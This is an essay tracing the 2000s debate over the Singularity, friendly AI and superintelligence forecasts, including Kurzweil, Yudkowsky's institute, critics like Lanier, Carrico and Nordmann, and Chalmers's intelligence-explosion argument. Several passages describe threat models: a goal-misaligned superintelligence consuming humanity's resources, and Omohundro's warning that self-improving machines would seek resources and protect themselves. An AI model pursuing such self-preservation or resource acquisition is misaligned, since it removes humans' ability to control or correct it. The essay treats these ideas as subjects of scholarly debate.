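# Science or Hype? The 2000s Dispute over Friendly AI and Superintelligence Forecasts

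## Who was arguing, and about what

In the 2000s a small group of writers, programmers and donors argued that machines would soon overtake human intelligence, and that little else in history would matter as much. Some looked forward to this, expecting abundance and very long lives. Others feared that such a machine would wipe people out unless its makers gave it the right goals, and they began work on what they called friendly AI. Critics replied that the predicted dates and probabilities were hype presented as science.

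The best-known believer was Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and entrepreneur. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, cofounded the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit at the centre of the friendly-AI effort. The critics were a looser group that included the computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and the science journalist John Horgan. Another critic, Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric, wrote against "superlative discourse", his term for talk that turns practical hopes for technology into promises of godlike power. In *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he compared the trouble with those promises to theologians' trouble reconciling God's omnipotence with his omniscience.

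### From Good to the Singularity Summits

The idea is much older than the movement. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture at IBM, the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he went further and claimed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He now called the process an "intelligence explosion", a term still in use. Instead of "ultraintelligent machine", later writers mostly say "superintelligence", meaning a machine or other mind that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain.

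Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, named the expected event the "singularity". His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first use of the word in print to a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*. The text that people went on quoting was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. It used the word for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and our existing models of the world stop working. Vinge thought this could happen through computers, large networks that "wake up", people joined very closely to their machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He expected it within about thirty years and considered human extinction a possible result.

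Yudkowsky turned the Singularity into a cause. Mark Plus had coined the word "Singularitarian", according to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, and it had meant someone who puts forward the idea that a Singularity is coming. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) narrowed it to someone who works to bring the event about. Kurzweil later used it more loosely, for anyone who has understood the Singularity and thought about what it means for their own life. In the ordinary sense, which falls between Yudkowsky's and Kurzweil's, a Singularitarian expects the Singularity and thinks people should act on that expectation now.

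Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The organisation took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. Its first stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In a notice to supporters, which ran as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity and that it was beginning to "evangelize" friendly AI to other AI projects.

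The main early document, the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), followed in June 2001. It defined friendly AI by its behaviour: once the system can make real plans in pursuit of goals, it benefits people and does not harm them, however advanced it becomes. The definition left open what mechanism would produce this behaviour, but ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed, on the ground that they fail in the long run. Later usage emphasised motives, so friendly AI came to mean advanced AI whose design keeps its goals good for people.

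Yudkowsky later called everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. According to Timelines, he came to see between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The Institute added the words "safe, stable" to its mission statement in 2007, and from 2010 the statement referred to improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology. The early documents are still fair evidence of what the founders told their first supporters, but a poor guide to what the Institute believed by the time most of the critics were writing.

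Meanwhile the subject found a large audience, mainly through Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which described a coming period of technological change so fast and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. The Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006 and ran the event through 2012. The science journalist Ronald Bailey put attendance at the second summit at about 600 in his report for *Reason*, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007).

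In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the subject. Its contributors included Horgan, Nordmann, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, and the economist Robin Hanson. Vinge wrote the closing piece. With a few exceptions, the editors had looked for people who had not publicly taken a side. But the opening essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, took a side by comparing the whole subject to the emperor's new clothes.

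### Three meanings of one word

By then people were using "the Singularity" to mean several different things. As early as March 2000, Yudkowsky had written to a programmers' magazine to complain that a columnist had used the word for the rapid pace of change, which he said was not its historical meaning (letter reposted to a mailing list in Yudkowsky 2001). Yudkowsky (2007) later distinguished three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

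The core claim of Kurzweil's school, *accelerating change*, is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, and forecasters can use them to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

The *event horizon* is Vinge's version, named after the boundary around a black hole past which nobody outside can see. On this view, human brains have produced all technology so far, and once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. To know where a chess computer will move, you would have to play as well as it does, and the same goes for anything a superhuman mind might do.

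Yudkowsky shared Good's idea of an *intelligence explosion*. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce greater intelligence, that intelligence can produce better technology in turn. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

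The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gave the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. That forecast contradicts the strong event horizon, under which no one can predict what such minds will do, and the strong intelligence explosion, under which progress would outpace the old curve.

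Yudkowsky was a party to the dispute he was classifying, and listed himself beside Good as an advocate of the intelligence explosion. Real people do not fit his categories neatly. Kurzweil relied on trend curves, but he also expected machines to redesign themselves from their own source code. The distinctions still matter for testing the claims. Data on past progress can confirm or weaken the accelerating-change school's case, but would reveal little about the intelligence explosion, which has no predicted date and depends on how much further improvement each gain in intelligence produces. The strong event horizon claim is awkward for everybody, since anyone who holds it can hardly go on to describe life afterwards. Few readers distinguished the three schools. When Kurzweil announced a Singularity University, Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reported the transhumanist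 writer Michael Anissimov's complaint that competing interpretations had left the word "Singularity" without useful meaning. The article also called Kurzweil's version the easiest to attack.

### A promise and a warning

Most of what Kurzweil predicted was very good news, though he called the period "neither utopian nor dystopian". He wrote that "our mortality will be in our own hands" and that we would be able to live as long as we want, which he distinguished from living forever. He expected the nonbiological part of human intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided brain by the end of the century. Because he thought people would merge with their machines, he hardly raised the question of machines taking over in its usual form.

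The Institute's claim differed on almost every point. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) opened *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by admitting that the Institute did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur. They suspected that AI was a software problem that needed new insight, and that faster hardware alone would not solve it. They did not see it as their job to predict whether things would go well or badly. They worried that a very capable machine could, out of indifference rather than malice, use the energy and materials that people need to live for some other goal.

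Both sides drew on the same sentence by Good but took different things from it. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quoted the whole sentence. Kurzweil used it as an epigraph but left out the proviso, which was the subject of the Institute's entire programme.

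The two sides overlapped. Kurzweil wrote a chapter on the dangers of new technology, including a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI. The Institute held out the prospect of an end to disease and richer lives if things went well, and its cofounder, Yudkowsky, had once gone much further. In a passage headed "Apotheosis", he wrote of endless growth and immortality for every human being, but allowed that superintelligences with no particular fondness for us might break us up into spare atoms. The Summits also included both messages. Bailey reported that at the 2007 meeting, Kurzweil predicted by video link that AI would arrive before 2030, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro warned that self-improving machines would try to acquire resources and protect themselves.

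So critics had some excuse for treating these views as one creed, as they often did. The essay that opened the *Spectrum* report, for example, conceded that there are "versions that dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", but spent most of its argument on people who want to upload their minds before they die. It is reasonable to suspect that this desire influences forecasts that immortality will arrive within the forecaster's lifetime, but it is a much weaker explanation of why someone would expect human extinction. The essay also put a conscious machine at the centre of every version, which is wrong about the Institute's. The danger Yudkowsky and colleagues described requires a machine that is good at achieving its goals, whether or not it feels anything.

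According to Wood's attendee account, *The Singularity will go mainstream* (2008), Horgan told the 2008 Summit that progress had been flat in fields such as nuclear fusion, gene therapy and the war on cancer, and accused Singularity advocates of using rhetoric better suited to religion than to science. Kurzweil replied that only fields that turn into information sciences grow exponentially. This was a real exchange about acceleration, but the central claim of the Institute, which hosted the Summit, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be deadly, and the truth of that claim depended on other questions.

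The confusion could also work against the Institute's critics if readers took the caution of its 2010 paper as support for Kurzweil's dates, which it does not provide.

### Three questions in one

"Is it science or hype?" contains at least three questions, but people on both sides tended to give it a single answer.

The claims differ in whether anybody can test them. A forecast gives a date or a probability for a defined future event, so events can count for or against it. Kurzweil's was that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s, though people will quarrel over what counts as passing. The Institute's website in 2004 was vaguer. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, quotes its claim that humanity would become able to create smarter-than-human intelligence "sometime in the next few years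 or decades", which nobody could have shown to be false for a very long time. The warning about goals is a conditional claim about what follows if someone builds a self-improving machine with goals of a certain kind. It has no date to score, but theory and experiments with weaker systems can bear on it.

Whether a claim can be tested is separate from whether the evidence supports it, and a vaguer claim may have better reasons behind it. At the 2007 Summit, Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, said that AI would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. His prediction was easy to check, but he offered it as his opinion.

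Advocacy is speech meant to move people to act, whether or not its factual claims are sound. Hype is narrower, consisting of claims that are stronger than their evidence and serve to attract money, attention or followers. *Creating Friendly AI* asked for tax-deductible donations in its preface, which makes it partly advocacy but doesn't show whether it was right. A belief also affects what people do, whether or not it is correct. The economist James Miller told the 2008 Summit that people who came to expect a Singularity would sign up for cryonics (freezing their bodies in the hope of revival) and avoid long-term investments. Wood came away sure that the idea would go mainstream, but called its truth "a slightly different question".

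Even under that definition of hype, a well-supported claim can serve as hype, because people seldom sell a claim on its own. Computing power did get steeply cheaper for decades, and a speaker can report this accurately, then let the audience extend its confidence to a promise about ageing, for which the price of chips is very weak evidence. Sometimes only the presentation is exaggerated. Kurzweil opened a 2001 outline of his book, which Molloy (2001) copied to a mailing list, by telling readers that they would get $40 trillion just by reading and understanding it, and he insisted that he was serious. By 2005, a heading in the book's section on the economics of the Singularity offered $80 trillion, "Limited Time Only". The heading doesn't help readers judge whether the economics are sound.

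Fear helps raise money in the same way. A careful person might defend the claim that "a superintelligence could destroy us, and we do not know when anyone will build one." Without "could" and the admission about timing, the claim would work better for fundraising but describe the evidence less accurately, even though the argument for it has not changed.

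## What the critics found in the texts

The critics built much of their case by looking for missing steps and undefined words in the believers' writings. A missing step is a fault in an argument, but the conclusion may still be true.

### Lanier on software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to six beliefs he kept meeting among his friends and colleagues in computing. The first three were that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, and that subjective experience either does not exist or does not matter. The fourth was that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture, and the fifth was that Moore's Law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed. The sixth, more dramatic belief was that biology and physics would merge with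 computer science and that computers would pass some critical point, perhaps around 2020, after which human life would be either impossible or very different. Lanier called this an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world.

He did not claim that everyone who accepted the first five beliefs accepted the sixth. He wondered whether the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in his view had stated the underlying outlook most sharply, saw some flaw that kept them from accepting the sixth. He suggested that the believers had confused ideal computers with real ones, and he asked readers to judge that point separately from his views on minds and reality. Readers should do so, because he admitted that those views rested partly on faith, whereas facts about software can support or undermine his point about computers.

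Lanier saw no evidence that people could write the program needed to start computers designing their own successors. He thought believers avoided this problem by expecting software to become clever by itself as computers became faster. But faster computers had not brought much better software. His new laptop took all night to index its files for searching, although it was far faster than the one he had used ten years earlier, which took about an hour.

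Lanier gave several reasons. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the time a computer takes to solve it. The parts of a system also improve at different rates, and the slow ones hold up the rest. His laptop's disks, for example, had improved faster than the connections to them. Large programs fill up with old code whose pieces do not quite fit together, and software "breaks before it bends". Lanier also doubted that one fast-changing part, such as a neural network, could grow until it rewrote everything else. He argued that in every known case, the part that changes fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

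This is a good argument against expecting faster chips alone to produce intelligent software. It is weaker against people who think new ideas will be necessary, as Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute did by 2010. Lanier allowed for such ideas himself, saying only that Moore's Law would not outrun the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He left open whether these problems came from human error or from the nature of software, and supported the second answer only with an analogy to evolution. Elsewhere he was bolder, writing that computers would not become superintelligent engineers if the last half century of software was any guide to the next. That is an extrapolation from a trend, like the ones he was attacking. AI systems have since learned to write working programs, so the trend was a poor guide on at least that point.

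Lanier also thought that belief in AI lowered people's standards. If a judge in a Turing test cannot tell the computer from the person, the computer may be clever, or the judge may have become less discerning. He saw standards already falling in the United States, where people took out unneeded loans to get better scores from credit-rating programs. His objection challenges the Turing test as a measure, which is a problem for Kurzweil because he used the test to define his forecast. It leaves open whether anyone can build an intelligent machine.

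Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument*, also published on Edge. He rejected the label of cybernetic totalist, and agreed with Lanier that subjective experience matters even though science cannot measure it. He complained that Lanier had misdescribed his thesis and had offered anecdotes and engineering frustrations instead of arguments. He argued that a wrong prediction by *Time* magazine in 1966 did not make every discussion of trends misguided. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase for how people absorbed in today's difficulties fail to see where their field is going. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. The internet then had only tens of thousands of nodes, but the number was doubling every year.

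Kurzweil's examples show that experts can misjudge a steep trend while working in the middle of it. In both examples, though, progress meant more of something countable, either letters of DNA or connected machines. It is much harder to say what a doubling of software quality would be. The laptop story is an anecdote, as Kurzweil said, but how computing time grows with problem size is ordinary computer science.

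Lanier also expected huge and sudden technological change. He feared it would divide the very rich from everyone else until the two were hardly the same species. He thought that people who treat technology as if it acted by itself give up responsibility for what they do with it.

### Carrico on promises and politics

Carrico put that concern about responsibility at the centre of his critique. *A Superlative Schema* matches each of the great promises of futurist writing with an attribute of God and a practical aim. Omniscience becomes superintelligence, whose practical counterpart is well-founded knowledge. Omnipotence becomes "superlongevity", whose counterpart is freely chosen healthcare. Omnibenevolence becomes "superabundance", the end of scarcity, whose counterpart is wealth held in common.

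Carrico argued that each promise gets its meaning from the practical aim and its emotional force from the divine attribute. People understand what superlongevity would be because they know what medicine does, but the thought of never dying excites them. He thought they lose sight of politics when they move from one to the other. People have to settle with one another who pays for healthcare and who consents to it, whereas superlongevity sounds like a technical achievement that each person can wait for. He said that his critique was not ultimately about technology, and he saw nothing to gain from being for or against technology at a level of generality "at which no technologies actually exist".

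In October 2007 a commenter on Carrico's blog, signing as "Utilitarian", answered him point by point. The commenter agreed that immortality and an economy without scarcity, taken literally, were radically unlikely, and that enthusiasts for molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) gave too little weight to politics when discussing its economic and security effects. But "Utilitarian" suspected that some of the complaint was about enthusiasts who did not share Carrico's political preferences. The commenter also saw nothing transcendental in the idea that AI self-improvement might at some point feed on itself and speed up.

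"Utilitarian" was right about that. Anyone can state the idea of an intelligence explosion without promising anything, and it is strange to classify the Institute's warning that a superintelligence might kill everyone as a promise. The matching is also rather loose, since living for a very long time is very different from being all-powerful. The political objection, however, becomes stronger if the technical claims are true. If a small nonprofit could bring about the Singularity, as the Institute originally hoped to, everyone else would have good reason to ask who had given it permission.

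Carrico weakened his case in how he dealt with opponents. He wrote that his critics were mostly people who thought politics irrelevant or who disapproved of his commitment to democracy and shared wealth. That leaves out readers who share his politics but still think someone may build these machines.

Carrico told "Utilitarian" that he would not discuss whether superintelligent machines were feasible, or when they might arrive, until he was persuaded that their advocates knew what "intelligent" meant. This is a sound rule for forecasts, since nobody can check a date for an undefined event. But another commenter in the discussion had pasted in a 2004 message in which Yudkowsky called intelligence "the power to know more accurately and choose between futures". That definition is too rough for checking a forecast date, but it is enough to start an argument about what a machine with that power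 would do. Carrico did not keep to his refusal either. When "Utilitarian" compared two ways advanced AI might come about, Carrico gave both a probability close to zero, a judgement about feasibility that needs a definition as much as the believers' judgements did.

Carrico did say that Singularitarian talk came close to one real problem, malicious software spreading through networks, but he added that people could work on that without joining a movement. "Utilitarian" found the comparison baffling, because a computer virus is not an agent with aims of its own. Carrico replied that all fears about technology are connected with fears about agency, about having power or lacking it. He may well have been right about the psychology, but the Institute's argument was about what a machine with goals would do, and explaining why people find that frightening does not answer it.

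### Nordmann on "if" and "then"

Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) is mainly about human enhancement, such as brain implants and greatly extended lives, but its analysis also applies to AI. Nordmann studied arguments that begin with a possible technology and end with a demand for attention now. The writer first presents the technology as something that might conceivably happen, but later treats it as inevitable.

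His clearest example was the campaign against ageing. One can legitimately say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But telling people who doubt the research today that they are complicit in murder assumes that the research will succeed within some relevant time, which is the point in dispute.

Nordmann said that philosophers have always used extreme scenarios, taking them seriously enough to learn from them but not to believe them. He objected only when people presented these scenarios as foresight. Those people, he argued, often confused what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build, and used up ethical concern, which he regarded as a scarce resource. While ethicists debated machines that would read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes change a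 patient's movements and mood.

He contrasted this with the response to global warming, where nobody was calling for an ethics of life in a flooded world. Politicians and the public had first become convinced that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and had then started looking for ways to slow it.

One of Nordmann's targets was a passage on AI by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He argued that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as moving from the claim that the outcome was uncertain to the claim that both outcomes were equally likely. He compared it to creationists' demand that biologists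 either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as just another unproven theory.

That reading goes too far. In the passage Nordmann quoted, Bostrom only asked readers to consider a possibility and did not call the two outcomes equally likely. Nordmann had more reason to complain about the phrase "at least as unwarranted", because someone with no particular evidence for AI by 2050 could use it to claim that their position is as well supported as the opposing one.

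The same test applies to the Singularity Institute. Its 2010 paper gave a conditional warning with no date. To argue from that warning that donors should give money now, the Institute needed two further premises, that the safety work would take a long time and that a superintelligent machine might arrive before that work was finished. Both premises are defensible, but each needs its own evidence.

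Nordmann's standard has a drawback, which "Utilitarian" raised on Carrico's blog in a remark about asteroids that did not mention Nordmann. The search for dangerous asteroids had started slowly, "Utilitarian" argued, because people did not spend much on it until they were more certain of the danger than they needed to be. If a disaster would be bad enough and the preparations slow enough, people who wait for it to become probable may wait too long. A critic therefore cannot dismiss the Institute's work just by showing that the scenario is unlikely. The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald later took a middle position in the debate that Nordmann had started. He thought that speculation has a place in reflection on future technology, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge they are offering and do not call the result applied ethics.

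Nordmann (2008) mainly criticised extrapolation from growth curves in *Singular Simplicity*, his article for the *IEEE Spectrum* report, but he also asked why so many people believed the story. Part of his answer was that experts can no longer check one another. They are sceptical of extraordinary claims within their own disciplines, but in a large collaboration the physiologist has to take the electronics engineer's word, and each hopes that the other's work will make their own more valuable. As he put it, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes", and nobody has much reason to challenge an outrageous claim.

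This plausibly explains how a false claim could survive, but it does not show that any particular claim is false. Climate science also depends on people in many fields trusting one another's results, and Nordmann had cited global warming as a case that the public had examined properly. So a claim is not discredited just because specialists took parts of it on trust.

Nordmann also argued that visions of the future divert public debate from problems that technology is already causing. He gave the example of the fear that tiny "lab on a chip" blood tests would soon have doctors routinely telling patients about diseases that nobody could treat. He thought this fear was very premature, because doctors already had more physiological data than they could use. The example is convincing, but it concerns only one medical debate. It would take experiments with audiences to find out whether talk of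 dangerous AI makes people care less about present harms.

A reader who signed as "TomC" made a sharper objection under the online version in 2009. He wrote that a history of accelerating technology was only supporting evidence for a singularity, not a necessary condition. The real question, he argued, was whether people could produce a self-improving AI, and Nordmann had hardly addressed it.

### The comparison with religion

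Horgan complained at the 2008 Summit that Singularity advocates talked like preachers, a common criticism. Glenn Zorpette's opening essay for IEEE Spectrum that year also questioned their motives. He was most bothered that believers predicted fabulous advances soon enough to give them hope of living forever themselves.

Yet Zorpette accepted much of the believers' picture. He called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and thought that re-creating consciousness in a machine was a matter of time. He reported that three of his contributors, Brooks, Koch and Tononi, were confident that it would happen. He disputed the predicted dates and the idea that people now alive could escape death by uploading their minds. The argument from motive applies well to those two claims, but it gives no reason to doubt that machines could become conscious, which Zorpette also believed.

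The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued, in Geraci and Robinson's summary, that the popular science of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrows its structure from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci attributed the belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds to apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture, and noted that different approaches are common in Japan.

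If he is right, Western audiences were ready for this story before they had heard any evidence for it, which is a good reason not to treat its popularity as a sign that it is true. But whether Good's argument for an intelligence explosion works does not depend on who finds it appealing.

Two papers from 2012 tried to turn the comparison into a philosophical argument. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) began with claims about events that are weighty, unseen and remote in time, using Christian miracles as their main examples. They held that a person can believe such a claim as a rationalist, an empiricist or a fideist, someone who believes on faith. They then tested the claim that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive within a century. They concluded that the argument for it that goes back to Good met neither the rationalist's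 standard nor the empiricist's, and that believers in the intelligence explosion were therefore fideists. They added that the Singularity might still happen, and that they were not calling it supernatural.

The three properties that Bringsjord and colleagues identify, being weighty, unseen and remote in time, do not help to separate true claims from false ones. A Moon landing had all three in 1900, and it later happened. They also tested a strong belief, that superintelligence will arrive. A more cautious person may think only that it has a fair chance of arriving this century and that the danger is worth some work. On the scale of justification they borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, the first step above an even balance is "probable", well short of "certain", and the cautious claim does not need to reach even that step. Their paper does count against people who announced the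 Singularity as a coming fact.

In *Software Immortals*, Proudfoot (2012) found that supporters of life after death through uploading, like the medieval rabbi Maimonides, promised a bliss that nobody on earth could understand. She objected that such a promise has very little content. Her main argument concerned Kurzweil and Moravec's view of identity, which held that a person is a pattern of information, so anyone whose brain pattern runs on a computer has survived. If someone ran Anna's pattern on two computers at once after her death, each copy would be Anna on this view. The copies would then also be the same person as each other, even if one lived on the internet and the other had a robot body near a distant star.

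Proudfoot argued that a promise to make only one copy would not help, because it is a practical answer to a logical problem. Treating identity as a matter of degree, so that a copy is partly the original person, avoids the first contradiction but creates other logical problems. It also offers little comfort, since it would be only half true that the person survived. Kurzweil accepted that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, but he kept the theory as his "personal philosophy". Proudfoot counted this as faith, because Kurzweil still believed a theory that his own admission showed to be false.

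The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, replying in the same volume, called much of this nitpicking. He said personal identity is vague and changes throughout life, so strict logical rules do not fit it. But he agreed with her that the resurrected software would not be the person who had died, because it would lack that person's body and surroundings. He thought that gradually replacing parts of a living body with electronics might preserve the person.

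Proudfoot's argument about the copies is the best one to come out of the comparison with religion, though it would work just as well against a theory of survival that did not resemble religious belief. It applies only to immortality. Even if the pattern theory fails, a superintelligent machine could still be possible and dangerous. Proudfoot noted that even if the Singularity hypothesis appeals to people as a treatment for the fear of death, this does not make it false.

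### What style and motive can show

In the discussion on Carrico's blog, "Utilitarian" conceded that Voss and another AI entrepreneur, Ben Goertzel, often made extreme claims about what was nearly practical, and that they had visibly been overconfident for years. Another commenter quoted Goertzel's estimate that about $5 million would be enough to create the Singularity from the software he already had. "Utilitarian" called such statements self-deception, salesmanship or both, and agreed that Singularitarians shared some basic motives with religious believers. But "Utilitarian" argued that people also take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, so the substance of the Singularitarians' claims had to be examined, and found it vastly more plausible than the claims of religion.

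This is a good reply when an author has given reasons, because readers can check them whatever the author was hoping for. It is weaker for a prediction like Voss's at the 2007 Summit. Listeners had only his judgement to rely on, so it matters a great deal that he ran an AI company. Many of the dates in this dispute rested partly on reasoning and partly on personal judgement, and the more judgement was involved, the more a reader needed to know about the person making the prediction.

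Motives can also suggest which way a person is likely to be wrong. The commenter "Utilitarian" accepted this, and said that critics of the leading figures should accuse them of bias, not lack of ability. "Utilitarian" thought it fair to mention Kurzweil's fear of death and the money he had made by popularising his ideas. Those facts are a reason to suspect that his dates are too early, but they don't establish that he is wrong, or by how many years. Critics have motives too. Carrico said openly that political commitments drove his critique, and it would be silly to reject it for that reason.

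A forecast's likeness to religious prophecy might also count against it because people have wrongly announced the end of the world many times. That record is a reasonable ground for initial doubt, but it matters much less once there is a mechanism to examine. One apocalyptic claim acquired a physical basis in the twentieth century. Nordmann himself cited, without any sign of disbelief, the philosopher Günther Anders's observation that since the invention of atomic weapons, humanity could bring about its own extinction at any time. Dismissing that danger because it sounded like Revelation would have been a serious mistake.

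The most serious objection to "Utilitarian" came from the commenter who had quoted Goertzel. This person said that the Singularitarians' arguments needed to be more than superficially plausible, because nobody inside the movement was analysing them impartially. The commenter blamed this on deference to a leader whom nobody could challenge. If that were true, errors would survive however clever the movement's members were, and outsiders would be right to discount its conclusions.

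"Utilitarian" answered that the movement had no single leader. The commenter said that Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Moravec and others substantially criticised one another's ideas, although Kurzweil, Goertzel and Yudkowsky had too many uncritical fans. Carrico, who was scathing about most of the group, said that he took Bostrom seriously but disagreed with many of his formulations. People who criticise one another about how and when superintelligence will arrive may never ask whether it will. "Utilitarian" also wanted an outside check, and proposed a professional study of what AI researchers believed, like those that climate experts had taken part in for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and was willing to help pay for it.

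## Arguments about what a superintelligence would do, and later tests

The dates and promises that the critics attacked rested on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and the Singularity Institute's argument about machines with the wrong goals. Nobody in the 2000s could test either argument on a machine close to the ones it described. Researchers can now test some steps of these arguments on working AI systems.

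### Good's argument in numbered steps

Good needed only a few sentences for his argument, and for decades academic philosophers mostly ignored it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out as premises and a conclusion, so that an opponent would have to say which step failed. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

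1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers read "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, which makes his version much less dramatic than Kurzweil's. He also added "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop. The proviso is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to refute by waiting, because if there is no superintelligence by 2400, a defender can still say that a defeater prevented it.

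Chalmers offered two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. He said proof that thinking depends on a process nobody can copy would count against the simulation argument, but he thought the evidence pointed the other way.

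Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Bostrom found a subtler problem with the appeal to evolution. Intelligence may evolve almost nowhere in the universe, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves lives in a place where it did, so our own existence is poor evidence that the process was easy. Chalmers, in a reply to his commentators also titled *The Singularity*, accepted enough of this objection to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

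The second premise depends on how people first build a human-level machine. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Hand-written programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution look more likely to be extendible.

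A method that reached human level but could not go beyond it would count against this premise. Chalmers mentioned the possibility, but he saw little reason to think that human intelligence is the upper limit. So far the evidence favours him, because deep learning is highly extendible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes deep learning, the dominant method for at least a decade, as a way of turning more data and computing power into steadily better performance.

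The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Chalmers assumed that if one designer is more intelligent than another by some ratio, it can build a machine that exceeds the best the other could build by at least the same ratio. He called this the proportionality thesis. If the first machine to surpass its makers is 10% more intelligent than they are, and the thesis holds at every step, intelligence grows like compound interest and increases at least a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), even an endless series of gains raises intelligence by only about 21% in total, and there is no explosion.

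Chalmers himself raised the possibility of diminishing returns and thought it was perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind. He answered that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person designs nothing of importance. One mathematician is weak evidence for a law about machines, though, and Turing was building on other people's mathematics. Yudkowsky and colleagues had little more evidence in 2010. They wrote that each improvement helps machines find further ones but that the easiest come first, and they gave reasons to expect a fast rate without measuring it. So people did say at the time what would refute the premise, but they did not say how to measure it, and "10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning.

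Chalmers partly avoided that problem with an argument that works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as skill at programming. The argument matters more widely only if improving that ability also improves others, such as skill at science or war, and he left open how far it would. This version is easier to test because researchers can measure how well a machine programs.

He also separated a gain in intelligence from a gain in speed. If computers double in speed after every two years of their designers' work, and the designers are programs running on those computers, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. The calculated speed becomes infinite after four years, though physical limits would stop its growth well short of that. Yudkowsky had published this calculation in 1996, and by 2010 he no longer endorsed the hardware-trend argument behind it.

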